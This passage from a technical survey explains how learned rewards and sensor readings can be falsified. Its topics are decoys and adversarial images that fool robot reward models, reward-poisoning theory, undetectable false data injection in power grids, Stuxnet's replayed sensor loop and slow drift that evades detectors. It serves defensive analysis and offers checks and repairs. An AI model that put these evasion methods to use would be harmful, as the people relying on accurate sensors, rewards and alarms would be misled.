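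0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

Robometer apparently detected that a drawer had opened but not which one. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to specify the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one.

Lee and colleagues found that, in their simulated tasks, reward models with smaller errors on held-out videos produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This doesn't conflict with the drawer experiment, because they measured task success, which rose there too. A good average score can predict that a robot will improve at its task and still not show that one particular mistake will become more common.

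### Why training increased both outcomes

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the exponential formula that also describes how a misleading reflection gains ground in training. The formula follows from what this kind of training tries to maximise. Let qᵢ be the share of attempts that end in outcome i before training, pᵢ the share afterwards, and rᵢ the reward for that outcome. Training looks for the shares that maximise

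Σ pᵢrᵢ − λ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The first sum is the average reward. The second is a penalty that grows as the new shares move away from the old ones, and λ is the weight of that penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another cannot improve the total. This requires rᵢ − λ log(pᵢ / qᵢ) to have the same value for every outcome. Solving for pᵢ gives

pᵢ = qᵢ × exp(rᵢ / λ) / Z

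where Z is the number that makes the shares add up to 1.

In an illustrative example, 17% of attempts succeed before training, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% fail in some other way. The reward model gives these outcomes rewards of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2, and λ is 0.5. The exponentials of reward divided by λ are about 4.95, 4.48 and 1.49. Multiplying them by the old shares gives 0.84, 0.63 and 1.03, which add up to 2.50, so the shares after training are about 34%, 25% and 41%.

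Successes and wrong-drawer attempts both become more common because both score well above the average reward of 0.38. Wrong-drawer attempts can increase even when the reward model scores them below successes. If the rewards of 0.8 and 0.75 were swapped, success would still rise to 31%, and wrong-drawer attempts would reach 28%.

When the penalty is much weaker, which of the two rewards is higher decides the outcome. With λ at 0.01 and a reward of 0.8 for the wrong drawer, the policy would almost always try the wrong drawer, and success would fall below 1%. Luo and colleagues saw a milder version of this in two training runs with a simpler method that only chose among 24 fixed patterns of random input to the policy. Wrong-object failures came to dominate, and success fell.

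Luo and colleagues also tested the rule on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block next to a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions. They therefore predicted that training would increase wrong stacks only if the decoy stood in that position. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two arrangements they tested.

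No attacker took part in these experiments, but the rule suggests what would happen if someone planted a decoy in the workspace that the reward model confuses with the target. Every image of the decoy would be genuine. The decoy would work only if the starting policy already acted on it occasionally, because the formula multiplies an existing share of attempts and cannot raise a share of zero. In the drawer example, a decoy that attracts 2% of attempts would attract only about 4% after training. The stacking results show that position also matters, and a badly placed decoy could lose all its influence during training. An attacker would therefore need to know a good deal about both the policy and the reward model, or be able to try several arrangements.

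### A check before training, and a repair

The rule also provides a check that takes little work. A team runs the starting policy a few hundred times, labels the outcomes and scores the videos with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, training will probably make them more common. The check was right in all nine cases where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. It should also work for a stray reflection or a planted decoy that is already present, but it cannot reveal interference that begins after the check.

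For the repair, Luo and colleagues copied the simulator's state after each attempt, moved every object the instruction did not name back to its starting position, and had Robometer score newly rendered images. A robot that had opened the upper drawer no longer got credit for it, because the new images showed that drawer in its starting position. As the table shows, wrong-object failures then stayed close to their original level. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, the repair eliminated them and raised correct stacks from 19% to 82%. Rendering the images again without moving anything did not help, so the improvement came from putting the objects back.

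A simpler rule, which withheld the reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

The repair needs an exact record of where every object is, which is available in a simulator but not in a real workspace. A robot practising in the real world would have to reconstruct the scene from its cameras, and falsified images would corrupt that reconstruction too.

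### Images altered on purpose

Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, carried out a deliberate attack on LeWorldModel, a system that plans actions from images. An encoder, the part of the system that turns an image into a list of 192 numbers, processes both the current camera image and a picture of the goal. The system then predicts where various sequences of actions would lead and picks the one that minimises

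(distance between the predicted final encoding and the goal encoding)²

The negative of this quantity works like a reward, because it is higher for outcomes that resemble the goal and the planner chooses actions to maximise it. It is also learned, because the encoder's training determined which differences between images count. In one task, a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. Moving the block by one pixel changed the encoding about three times as much as moving the agent the same distance. Several of the reward models that Liang and colleagues surveyed also score an image by its distance to a goal.

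The attacker first renders and encodes a scene in which the block is in a different place. The attacker then adjusts each pixel of the real goal picture, by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels, until the picture's encoding is close to that of the false scene. This takes about half a second on one graphics processor, and people can hardly see the difference. The planner then works towards the false goal.

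In 300 episodes of the block-pushing task, the attack on the goal picture cut the success rate from 87% to 32%. Changing the live camera images instead had a similar effect. With changes of up to 8 levels to the goal picture, success fell to 21%, and the block ended closer to the false goal than to the real one in 65% of episodes. Random changes of the same size had no effect on success.

This last result also limits what the shirt-folding test can show. A model that tolerates glare and a green tint may still fail under much smaller changes designed to exploit that particular model.

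Bhosikar and colleagues had several advantages that an outside attacker might lack. They knew the encoder's internal parameters, which are public, and changed digital images directly instead of altering a physical scene. All the tasks were simulated. The effect depended on the task. Success in moving a cube fell only from 70% to 54%, partly because the cube was already close enough to its goal at the start of 73% of episodes. The planner did not learn from its successes or mistakes, so a false goal misled it only while that goal was in place.

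Attacks on robot policies offer indirect evidence that an attacker could use a physical object to fool a reward model. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) describes small coloured patches that disrupt a robot's actions when they appear in the camera's view. In some simulated tasks, the patches reduced the success rate to zero. They work on the same principle as stickers that make a classifier misread a stop sign. However, these attacks changed the actions of a trained policy, not the reward from which a policy learns. Making a robot fail is also easier than producing a high score for a failure, because many different wrong actions will ruin a task.

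In *Image Hijacks* (2024), Bailey, Ong and colleagues optimised images that made a vision-language model produce text of the attacker's choosing. RoboReward is also a vision-language model, and Lee and colleagues have published its parameters, so an attacker could try the same method to find images that produce a grade of 5. To influence training, the images would have to work across many episodes in which the robot moves differently, and the attacker would need a way to get them into the video. The experiments on RoboReward, Robometer, SOLE-R1 and RARM described above did not include such an attack, so they do not show how difficult it would be.

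## How much false reward does it take to change what is learned?

If a camera makes one failed attempt look like a success, the robot receives one wrong reward. Whether such errors change the policy it learns depends on their size, their frequency and which behaviours they favour. Most of what researchers know about this comes from mathematical work on reward poisoning, in which an attacker changes rewards during training so that the learner ends with a policy the attacker prefers.

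### Two actions and 10,000 rounds

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between action A, which truly earns 1.0, and action B, which earns 0.6. An attacker lowers the reading by 0.5 whenever the learner tries A, so A appears to earn 0.5. The learner compares the averages and settles on B. If it tries A 200 times in 10,000 rounds, the attacker has distorted the rewards by 100 units in total. The learner has lost 0.4 in each of the other 9,800 rounds, or 3,920 units.

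The attack requires little tampering because the attacker needs to change readings only while the learner explores. Once the learner prefers B, it rarely produces a reading that the attacker needs to change. The table compares this attack with two less efficient ones. In each case the observed averages end up 0.1 apart, so the table assumes the learner tries the seemingly worse action 200 times.

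| Attack | A appears to earn | B appears to earn | Learner settles on | Total distortion | True reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower A by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | B | 100 | 3,920 |
| Lower A by 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | A | 2,940 | 80 |
| Raise B by 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | B | 4,900 | 3,920 |

Lowering A's reward by 0.3 still leaves it above B's, so the attacker tampers with the reward in almost every round and achieves almost nothing. Raising B's reward works, but the attacker has to maintain the increase for as long as the learner keeps choosing B.

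*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) proves a general version for bandits, which are problems with a fixed set of actions and a situation that doesn't change. An attacker who pushes the rewards of every other action below the target's can make the learner choose the target in nearly all of T rounds, with total distortion that grows only with the logarithm of T. At that rate, a learner that tries A 200 times in 10,000 rounds would try it 300 times in a million. The distortion rises from 100 to 150 units, while the true loss rises to almost 400,000. An attacker who does not know the true averages can estimate them from the rewards as they arrive, but this adds distortion that depends on how noisy the rewards are. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves that, for one learning algorithm, logarithmic distortion is enough even if the attack must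 be stealthy.

*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that even bandit algorithms designed for rewards with no stable pattern are vulnerable. If such a learner's regret over T rounds grows as T to the power α, with α below 1, the total false reward needed for the attack grows no faster than that. With α = ½, a hundred times as many rounds would multiply the total by ten. The algorithm is guaranteed to do well on observed rewards, and the faster it abandons an action that looks worse, the less false reward the attacker needs. Against a learner that kept trying A in 2% of rounds, the attacker would need 10,000 units over a million rounds instead of 150, but that learner would also lose some reward when nobody was tampering.

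### False rewards in sequences of actions

A robot's actions also determine what situation it faces next. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each state s. This value is the reward for the action plus the discounted rewards that would follow if the learner then acted as well as possible. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards

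r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the observed reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. A false reward first changes the estimate for the action that produced it. Through the second term, it then changes the estimates for actions that lead there. With γ = 0.9, a false reward of 1 for reaching some spot adds 1 to the value of the last move towards it, 0.9 to the move before that, and about 0.35 to a move ten steps earlier.

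Huang and Zhu analyse Q-learning with consistent falsification, where the same action in the same state always receives the same false cost. They prove that the estimates still converge, as they would without an attack, but lead to the best policy for the false costs. They also prove that if no cost is off by more than Δ, no estimate is off by more than Δ / (1 − γ) after convergence. The largest possible error is therefore 10 times the largest falsification when γ is 0.9 and 100 times when it is 0.99. *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Zhu, 2020) extends the analysis to temporal-difference learning, which estimates how good a fixed policy is. The error an attacker can add is again at most a constant times the size of the attack.

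The same bound implies that if some estimate must move by D before the target policy looks best, the falsification must reach at least (1 − γ)D. Huang and Zhu also give exact conditions for the attack to succeed, with one inequality for each state and each action the attacker wants the learner to reject. An attacker who knows how the environment behaves can calculate the smallest sufficient falsification with standard software.

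Some attackers can reach only part of the environment, such as a GPS spoofer whose transmitter covers one street. Huang and Zhu show that such an attacker may still be able to teach a vehicle the attacker's preferred actions, whatever the true costs elsewhere. Roughly, from every point outside that street, the preferred action must bring the vehicle more of the false reward, or bring it sooner, than any other action would. A large enough false reward in the street then outweighs everything else. However, the proof lets the false reward grow without limit, which a reward model that returns scores between 0 and 1 does not allow.

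### How large must each false reward be?

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, limit the attacker's change to any single reward to Δ. In their example, the learner moves along a row of five positions. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal at the right end gives 1. The attacker wants the learner to walk into the wall whenever it is at the left end.

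The published thresholds match a discount factor γ of 0.9. At that value, heading right from the left end is worth about 0.39, and bumping into the wall before heading right is worth about 0.25, so the gap is about 0.14. This gap determines two thresholds:

(1 − γ) × gap / 2 ≈ 0.0069

(1 + γ) × gap / 2 ≈ 0.132

If Δ is below 0.0069, the learner eventually finds the true best policy whatever the attacker does. If Δ is above 0.132, the attacker can make the learner follow the target policy in all but a limited number of steps. The theorems don't cover values between these thresholds, and this range widens as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.9 the upper threshold is 19 times the lower one, and at 0.99 it would be 199 times.

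How quickly the attack works depends on what the attacker can see. With Δ at 0.2, Zhang and colleagues tested an attack that fixed the false reward for each state and action in advance. The learner's estimates disagreed with the target policy in an average of 9,430 of 100,000 steps. With Δ at 1, an attacker who could read the learner's current estimates and adapt to them reduced this to 30.4 steps. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of adapting, because the adaptive attacker was also allowed larger changes. But adapting helps in theory too, since the time a fixed attack needs can grow exponentially with the number of states, and an adaptive attack avoids this if it targets only a few states.

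The lower threshold offers little protection to a robot whose rewards come from a camera. Suppose the reward is 1 for opening a drawer and γ is 0.99. Wasting one step then lowers the value by about 1%, so a good action is worth at most about 0.01 more than a useless one. The guarantee covers false rewards of up to 0.01 × 0.01 / 2, or 0.00005 per step, but a single false success changes a reward by 1.

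Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions receive more widely separated rewards. This helps if the attacker can change the reward only by a fixed amount, but not if a false image makes a failure count as a success. In that case, multiplying the reward for success by ten also multiplies the false reward by ten.

### False rewards and false states in stored data

Many learners train on previously collected records. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019) studied a learner that uses such records to estimate how its environment responds and what each action earns, then calculates the best policy. They proved that an attacker who can set the stored rewards to any value can make the learner adopt any policy, without changing the recorded states or actions.

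The paper's smallest example has two states and two actions. Staying put earns 1 and moving to the other state earns 0, so with a discount factor γ of 0.9, staying is worth 10 and moving is worth 9. The attacker swaps the rewards in four records, so that moving appears to be worth 10 and staying 9. A learner trained on these records moves at every step and earns no true reward.

In a larger task, where the learner had to navigate a grid with walls, the attacker diverted the route with changes of total size 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards (both figures are the square root of a sum of squares). A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the work, objected that a small percentage of this kind means little, because one very large change to a single record might be enough and would still look small when divided by the number of records. This objection applies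 more to a power sensor, whose corrupted readings can be enormous, than to a reward model limited to a five-point scale.

An attacker who alters stored data also loses the advantage that exploration gives. If the data contain 5,000 records of A and 5,000 of B, lowering A's average by 0.5 takes 2,500 units of distortion instead of 100, because all 5,000 records of A already exist. But the attacker needs access only once. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) notes that attacks on a few records can be easier to carry out and harder to detect.

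False state readings can redirect a policy even if every stored reward is correct. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems* (King, Do and Chen, 2023) studies a controller that knows the formula for its costs but has to estimate from records how a machine responds to commands. The attacker changes only the recorded measurements, such as positions and speeds. The attacker first finds the false description of the machine that is closest to the true one while making the target policy optimal, then simulates this false machine and replaces the real measurements with simulated ones. The learner then computes the best policy for the false machine, which is the attacker's target policy.

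King and colleagues tried this on two simulated systems. A linear controller consists of gains, numbers that set how strongly it reacts to each measurement. In a system with random parameters, seven of the eight gains came out within 0.02 of the attacker's target, and the eighth was 9.22 instead of 9.36. In a car's suspension, the first gain moved from −0.31 to −1.70, close to the target of −1.74, but the third moved only from 30.5 to 30.8 when the target was 32.1. The suspension took slightly longer to settle.

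King and colleagues call their attack sensor spoofing, although their attacker edits stored data and knows the learner's entire procedure. The edited measurements no longer match the recorded costs, so a learner that recalculated the costs could detect the mismatch, unless the attacker had changed the recorded costs too.

### A test for whether a cheap attack exists

Some environments resist poisoning even when the learner takes no precautions. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) devised a test that identifies these environments. They call a policy attackable if, as the number of training episodes T grows, the learner follows the policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes and the total distortion grows more slowly than T.

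The test applies to environments where a list of features describes each action in each state. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the probabilities of what happens next depend on them in a similar way. The test searches for false weights that would make the attacker's policy look best, under three constraints:

1. In every state that the attacker's policy visits, its action must be worth more than any other action by at least a margin ε.
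2. The attacker's preferred actions must keep their true rewards. The attacker then pays nothing when the learner complies, which is what made lowering A so cheap in the two-action example.
3. The weights must stay within a fixed size, so the attacker cannot succeed just by using enormous rewards.

Standard software finds the largest possible ε. If it is positive, an attack can succeed with a total amount of false reward that grows more slowly than the length of training. This works against any learner that eventually stops choosing actions that look worse. If ε is zero or negative, no such attack can force LSVI-UCB, an ordinary learning algorithm, to follow the attacker's policy. The attacker could still succeed with a total that grows in proportion to the length of training.

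Resistance to false rewards arises when actions share features. Suppose a heater has low, medium and high settings, and the reward is a straight-line function of the setting. No straight line is higher in the middle than at both ends, so no false weights can make "medium" the best setting. If the attacker lowers the line at both ends, the middle falls too. The attacker can easily make "high" look best by lowering the line at the low end and holding it in place at the high end.

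A learner that keeps a separate estimate for each setting lacks this protection, since the attacker can lower two of the estimates and leave the third alone. For these learners, the test reproduces the upper threshold of Zhang and colleagues as a special case. The restriction that protects the straight-line learner would also prevent it from discovering that "medium" was the best setting, if that were true.

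Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks. The attacker wanted a robot to run backwards, a car to climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum to stay at a right angle instead of upright. These tasks do not have the required linear form, so a neural network first learned features that approximated it. This step is partly random, so the same task could come out as attackable in one run and resistant in another. The researchers collected 100 cases of each result and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes.

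In the cases that the test classed as attackable, the learner adopted the attacker's behaviour 97–100% of the time, depending on the task. The attack also succeeded in 7–12% of the cases classed as resistant, so a resistant result was less reliable than an attackable one. Each result applies only to one target policy and one set of learned features, so a team that retrained the features would have to repeat the test. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also caution that the result may not hold for the original task.

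### An inflated reading that nothing contradicts

Faults can mislead a learner without any attacker, and knowing that readings may be false does not necessarily help. Everitt and colleagues prove this for a deliberately easy environment, where the learner can go to any state and stay there, most states have fairly high true rewards, and at most two have false readings. They consider two idealised learners. One maximises observed reward. The other treats each reading as evidence that may be false, and maximises the true reward it expects. In the worst case, both miss almost all the true reward they could have earned.

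Suppose there are ten states with readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The first learner visits them all and settles on the one that reads 1.0. But the readings would be the same if that state's true reward were 0.1 and the true reward of the state that reads 0.1 were 1.0. In that environment, the learner loses 0.9 at every step from then on. With n states, the loss per step is 1 − 1/n.

The second learner might distrust a perfect score and choose the state that reads 0.9. The proof covers this case with an environment in which 0.9 is the false reading. Whichever state the learner comes to prefer, some environment gives the same readings but makes that state one of the worst. The proof applies to every learner except those whose initial beliefs leave them with no preferred state.

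This is a worst case, and most pairs of faults would do less damage. However, searching for the highest reading also leads a learner towards the most inflated one. Everitt and colleagues argue that the problem arises because a learner normally sees the reward for a state only while it is in that state. Each time the drawer robot returns to the spot with the misleading reflection, it gets the same false reading, and nothing it sees elsewhere contradicts that reading.

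Temporary faults behave differently, depending on their direction. If a reading is too high for a while, the learner keeps coming back, so it soon collects accurate readings once the fault has gone. If a reading is too low, the learner stays away, and the error can outlast the fault. In the two-action example, suppose that the interference with A stops after 10,000 rounds. A's average over 200 tries is 0.5, and the learner needs more than 50 accurate readings to lift it above 0.6. If the number of tries keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds, this takes about 90,000 more rounds. (Many algorithms would be somewhat quicker, because they try A more often as its average recovers.)

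### What an attacker can do through a sensor

Most of these theorems assume the attacker can set the reward exactly at every step. But someone spoofing a sensor has to work through light, heat or radio, may react late or disturb the wrong reading, and usually cannot see what the learner has learned so far.

This lack of knowledge rules out only some attacks. Huang and Zhu classify attackers by what they know, from an omniscient attacker who knows every true cost to a blind one who knows nothing. A person who hangs a photograph in front of a lens and leaves becomes a blind attacker. Yet if the false reading depends only on where the robot is and what it does, the falsification is consistent, and their convergence theorem covers it. In principle, a well-designed physical object could also carry out the fixed attack of Zhang and colleagues, but not their much faster adaptive attack, which requires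 the learner's current estimates at every step.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also describe an attacker who starts without a model of the environment and estimates what they need during training. Under further assumptions, the amount of tampering required grows roughly as T to the power ¾, so a hundred times as many episodes would require about 32 times as much. But this attacker still observes every state and action and can replace every reward, which fits an intruder on the data link better than someone spoofing a sensor with a lamp or loudspeaker.

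Imprecision matters less than it might seem, provided that it does not blur the difference between actions. Random variation around the intended distortion averages out. In the two-action example, suppose that the attacker lowers a share p of A's readings by 0.5, but also lowers a share q of B's by mistake. The learner switches to B only if

0.5 × (p − q) > 0.4

so p must exceed q by more than 80 percentage points. Hitting 90% of A's readings and 5% of B's is enough, while hitting 90% and 15% is not.

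The effect of a delay depends on when the system computes the reward. If the learner receives a reward at every step, a disturbance that comes one step late changes the reward for the next action, which may be the one the attacker wants to encourage. A single score at the end of an episode is easier to attack. In Lee and colleagues' drawer experiment, an attacker would have had up to 70 steps to see what the arm was doing and put a false image in place.

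A score with a fixed range can block the attack that needs the least tampering. Suppose opening the right drawer scores 1 and opening the wrong one scores 0. An attacker who hides every real success can lower the right drawer's score only to 0, which produces a tie. To make the robot prefer the wrong drawer, the attacker has to create false successes there for as long as the robot keeps opening it. In the theory this is the larger attack, since each false reward adds to the total. In practice, a reflection or a planted object can keep producing false successes with no further effort. The main constraint on the attacker may then be the risk that somebody notices it.

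The safety guarantees are harder to carry over than the attacks. Huang and Zhu's minimum falsification and Zhang and colleagues' lower threshold both assume that the learner observes the true state and keeps a separate estimate for each state and action. The second assumption fails for a neural network, because changing one estimate also changes others. The first fails when a spoofed satellite receiver both guides a vehicle and supplies its reward. Experiments by King and colleagues indicate that false states can redirect a policy without any change to the rewards, so a small error in the reward does not prove that such a vehicle will learn the right route.

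## When can tampering not be seen in the readings?

Tampering is invisible when an untampered system could equally well have produced the false readings. Whether an attacker can arrange this depends on what the defender knows apart from the readings.

### Two houses with the same readings

Everitt and colleagues examine the extreme case, in which the learner knows nothing about which errors are possible. Their No Free Lunch theorem pairs every environment with a mirror image. The mirrored environment has the same states and actions, but its true reward in state s is 1 − R(s) instead of R(s), and its corruption function is C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x). The learner there observes

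C⁻(s, 1 − R(s)) = C(s, R(s))

which is also what it observes in the original environment. The two reversals cancel, so no amount of experience can reveal which of the two environments the learner is in.

Suppose that the household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower could bake cakes instead:

| | Shower | Baking |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward, both houses | 1 | 0.6 |
| True reward, original house | 0 | 0.6 |
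| True reward, mirrored house | 1 | 0.4 |

A robot that always stands in the shower loses 0.6 per step in the original house and nothing in the mirrored one. If it always bakes, these losses are swapped. If it splits its time equally, it loses 0.3 per step in each house. Whatever the robot does, its losses in the two houses add up to 0.6, so it loses at least 0.3 in one of them. The theorem's factor of two comes from this sum. In the worst case, every learner has at least half the regret of the worst possible policy.

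The proof needs the set of possible environments to include every reward function and every corruption function, so nothing connects the observed reward to the true one. Everitt and colleagues therefore call the result unsurprising. The theorem no longer applies once the designers can limit the corruption. For example, if the house had ten more rooms with accurate readings of 0.6, all ten readings would be false in the mirrored house. A designer who knew that at most three rooms could have false readings could then rule out the mirrored house. Everitt and colleagues also consider safe states, such as a laboratory where the designers have made sure that the reward is correct.

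Such limits rule out the mirror image but not every misleading environment. In the earlier ten-state example, two false readings were enough to mislead the learner.

The theorem is about rewards and assumes the learner has only states and observed rewards, but many real systems have more information to check readings against. Engineers often know how pressures, flows or positions should relate to each other, and tampering then stays hidden only if the false readings are consistent with those relations.

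### False readings that agree with each other

Suppose two sensors measure how far a drawer is open, and both read 10 centimetres. The system averages the readings to get an estimate, then subtracts it from each reading, which leaves two residuals of zero. If an attacker adds 2 centimetres to both readings, the estimate rises by 2 centimetres and the residuals stay at zero. If the attacker adds 2 centimetres to only one reading, the estimate rises by 1 centimetre and the residuals become 1 and −1. These residuals show that the sensors disagree, but not which one is wrong.

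Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general version. A grid's control centre uses meter readings z to estimate quantities x that it cannot measure directly, such as voltage angles. In the simplified model they studied, the two are related by

z = Hx + e

where the matrix H describes the layout and electrical properties of the grid and e is measurement error. The usual estimate is

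x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The control centre suspects bad data if the residuals z − Hx̂ are too large overall.

Now let the attacker choose any error c and add Hc to the readings. The estimate increases by (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc, which is simply c. The new residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

so they are the same as before, however large c is. Making the alarm more sensitive would not help. In the drawer example, H is a column of two ones and c is 2, so Hc adds 2 to each reading.

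An attacker rarely controls every meter. Liu and colleagues proved that with m meters and n unknown quantities, any m − n + 1 meters are enough to introduce some hidden error. The two drawer sensors measure one quantity, so the attacker needs both. The largest simulated grid had 1,122 meters and about 300 unknowns, so about 820 meters guarantee that an attack exists. An attacker with a random 30% of the meters could still introduce a hidden error about 60% of the time in that grid and 10% of the time in a smaller one. An attacker who could choose the meters needed only four to introduce some hidden error, and in most cases ten to introduce a specific error in one chosen quantity.

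The main obstacles are knowing the grid's layout and getting access to its meters. In a longer article with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that a grid's layout often changes because of maintenance and equipment failures, and that many meters are in protected substations. They also warn that the simplified model becomes inaccurate for large grids, and that experienced operators might notice something odd.

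An attack can also succeed after it triggers the alarm. *Data Attacks on Power Grids* (Deka, Baldick and Vishwanath, 2015) describes attacks that make the control centre treat correct measurements as the false ones. These attacks need fewer falsified meters than a fully hidden attack. If three drawer sensors all read 10 and an attacker raises two of them to 12, the average is 11.3 and the untouched sensor has the largest residual. A system that discards the reading with the largest residual then removes the correct one and estimates 12.

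The grid estimate uses readings from a single moment. In *False data injection attacks in control systems*, Mo and Sinopoli (2010) extended the analysis to systems that change over time, where software predicts each new reading from earlier ones. An attacker who controls some of the sensors in such a system may still be able to avoid the alarm, but has to design the false readings as a sequence. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues also found that detectors that only observe can fail against attackers who know the model and can access some of the system's inputs and outputs.

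These results concern state estimates, but the same algebra applies to a reward calculated from one. For example, a cooling system might earn more reward for using less electricity, with one meter measuring the chillers, another the rest of the building, and a third the total. An attacker could teach the controller to prefer a particular action by subtracting 10 kilowatts from both the chiller reading and the total whenever the controller takes that action. The first two readings would still add up to the third.

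The result carries over less exactly to cameras, because no fixed matrix connects a scene to its image. The attacker would still have to keep the readings consistent with each other. For example, if the system compares the video with the robot's joint sensors, the false video must show the gripper in the position those sensors report, but many reward models don't make this comparison.

### Playing back an old recording

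An attacker who replays old readings doesn't have to calculate consistent ones, because the readings were consistent when the sensors produced them. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware aimed at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reports that an early version took over the controllers of a system that protected the centrifuges. It let the real signals through until certain conditions occurred in the plant, then recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and looped them to the operators' screens and any alarm software.

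The malware closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but not out, which raised the pressure. The plant's original control program kept running, but it received recorded values, and its commands no longer had any effect. Langner reconstructed this from the malware's code and information about the plant, and cautions that the actual damage is unclear.

Replaying old sensor readings requires little knowledge of how a system works. Stuxnet's creators used their detailed knowledge mostly to cause damage without making the cause obvious. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, describes a simpler attacker who takes over the sensors of a control system in steady operation, records their readings for a while, and repeats the recording during the attack. He compares this to intruders who play back old security video.

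A detector that compares each reading with a prediction may miss a replay of recorded readings. It bases its predictions on earlier readings and on the controller's commands, which are also calculated from the readings. During a replay, the predictions therefore often converge to the ones made during the recording, and so do the residuals (the differences between readings and predictions). If the difference between the two sets of predictions halves at each step, ten steps reduce it to about a thousandth of its initial size. In some systems the difference grows instead, which exposes the replay.

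The recording also has to fit the present situation. If the operators change the target temperature from 20 to 22 degrees, a recording from the day before will not show the change. Someone can change the commands on purpose to test for this. Real sensor noise does not repeat digit for digit, so software could detect a looped recording by searching for identical stretches of data. The attacker could avoid this by adding fresh noise.

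Stuxnet and Sinopoli's analysis both concern process control, but replay may be easier against a reward model that scores video. RoboReward, for example, should give an old recording of a successful drawer opening the same high score as before, because it can compare the recording only with the instruction. The attacker needs one good recording and access to the camera link, but doesn't need to know the model's parameters.

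Comparing the video with the arm's actual movements would make it harder to pass off an old recording as live. A robot in training varies its movements from one episode to the next, so the recording would rarely match.

### Drift that recalibration absorbs

Lenses get dirty and mounts sag, so a fixed standard for normal readings would eventually trigger constant alarms. Many systems therefore adjust regularly to gradual changes in their sensors, and an attacker can exploit this by altering the readings slowly.

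Suppose a system compares each day's temperature reading with a baseline and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 0.5°C. An attacker who makes the reading rise by 0.05°C a day would trigger a fixed baseline's alarm on day 11. But suppose the system also moves the baseline a fraction α of the way towards each new reading. A reading that rises by d per day then settles at a distance of d/α ahead of the baseline. The attack stays hidden as long as

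d ≤ α × alarm threshold

With α at 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5°C, the attacker can add up to 0.05°C a day, or about 18°C in a year. Slower recalibration would reduce this amount, but it would also cause more false alarms when a sensor drifts on its own.

Even without recalibration, an attacker can avoid detection by keeping false readings within the error the detector tolerates. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) calculates how much damage an attacker can do to a control system without triggering an alarm, and quantifies the advantage of detectors that use past readings over those that check each reading alone.

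Liu and colleagues extended their grid attack in a similar way in 2011, hiding extra error within the measurement error that control centres normally accept.

Attackers can also tamper with a sensor's calibration. At Natanz, separate pressure controllers opened exhaust valves when the pressure got too high. Langner infers, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet overwrote the calibration that converts a sensor's electrical signal into a pressure reading, so that any signal counted as normal.

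These findings come from industrial plants and power grids and apply only partly to learned rewards. A learner compares actions, so an attacker who wanted to steer it would have to make the false reading grow only after certain actions. A system that recalibrates separately for each action might absorb that growth into its baseline and miss the tampering, but a system with one baseline for all actions might detect that one action's readings were drifting away from the rest.

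### Observations that obey the laws of motion

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies how to deceive a trained policy without leaving evidence in its observations. It compares the probabilities of whole sequences of observations and actions with and without the attack. If the probabilities are identical, the attack is perfectly illusory, and even an ideal detector does no better than chance.

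The smallest example has two starting states, with probabilities of ⅓ and ⅔. The policy sees the state and picks one of two actions. The published results are consistent with a reward of 2 for the right action in the rarer state, ½ for the right action in the more common state, and 0 for a wrong action, so the policy's average reward is 1. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the policy then sees the rarer state in two thirds of episodes instead of one third, which makes the attack detectable.

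The perfect attack always misreports the rarer state but misreports the more common one only half the time, so the policy still sees the rarer state in a third of episodes and the more common one in two thirds. The policy acts correctly only in the third of episodes where the more common state is reported truthfully, so its average reward is ⅓ × ½ = ⅙. An attacker that didn't need to stay hidden could reduce the reward to zero by always misreporting both states.

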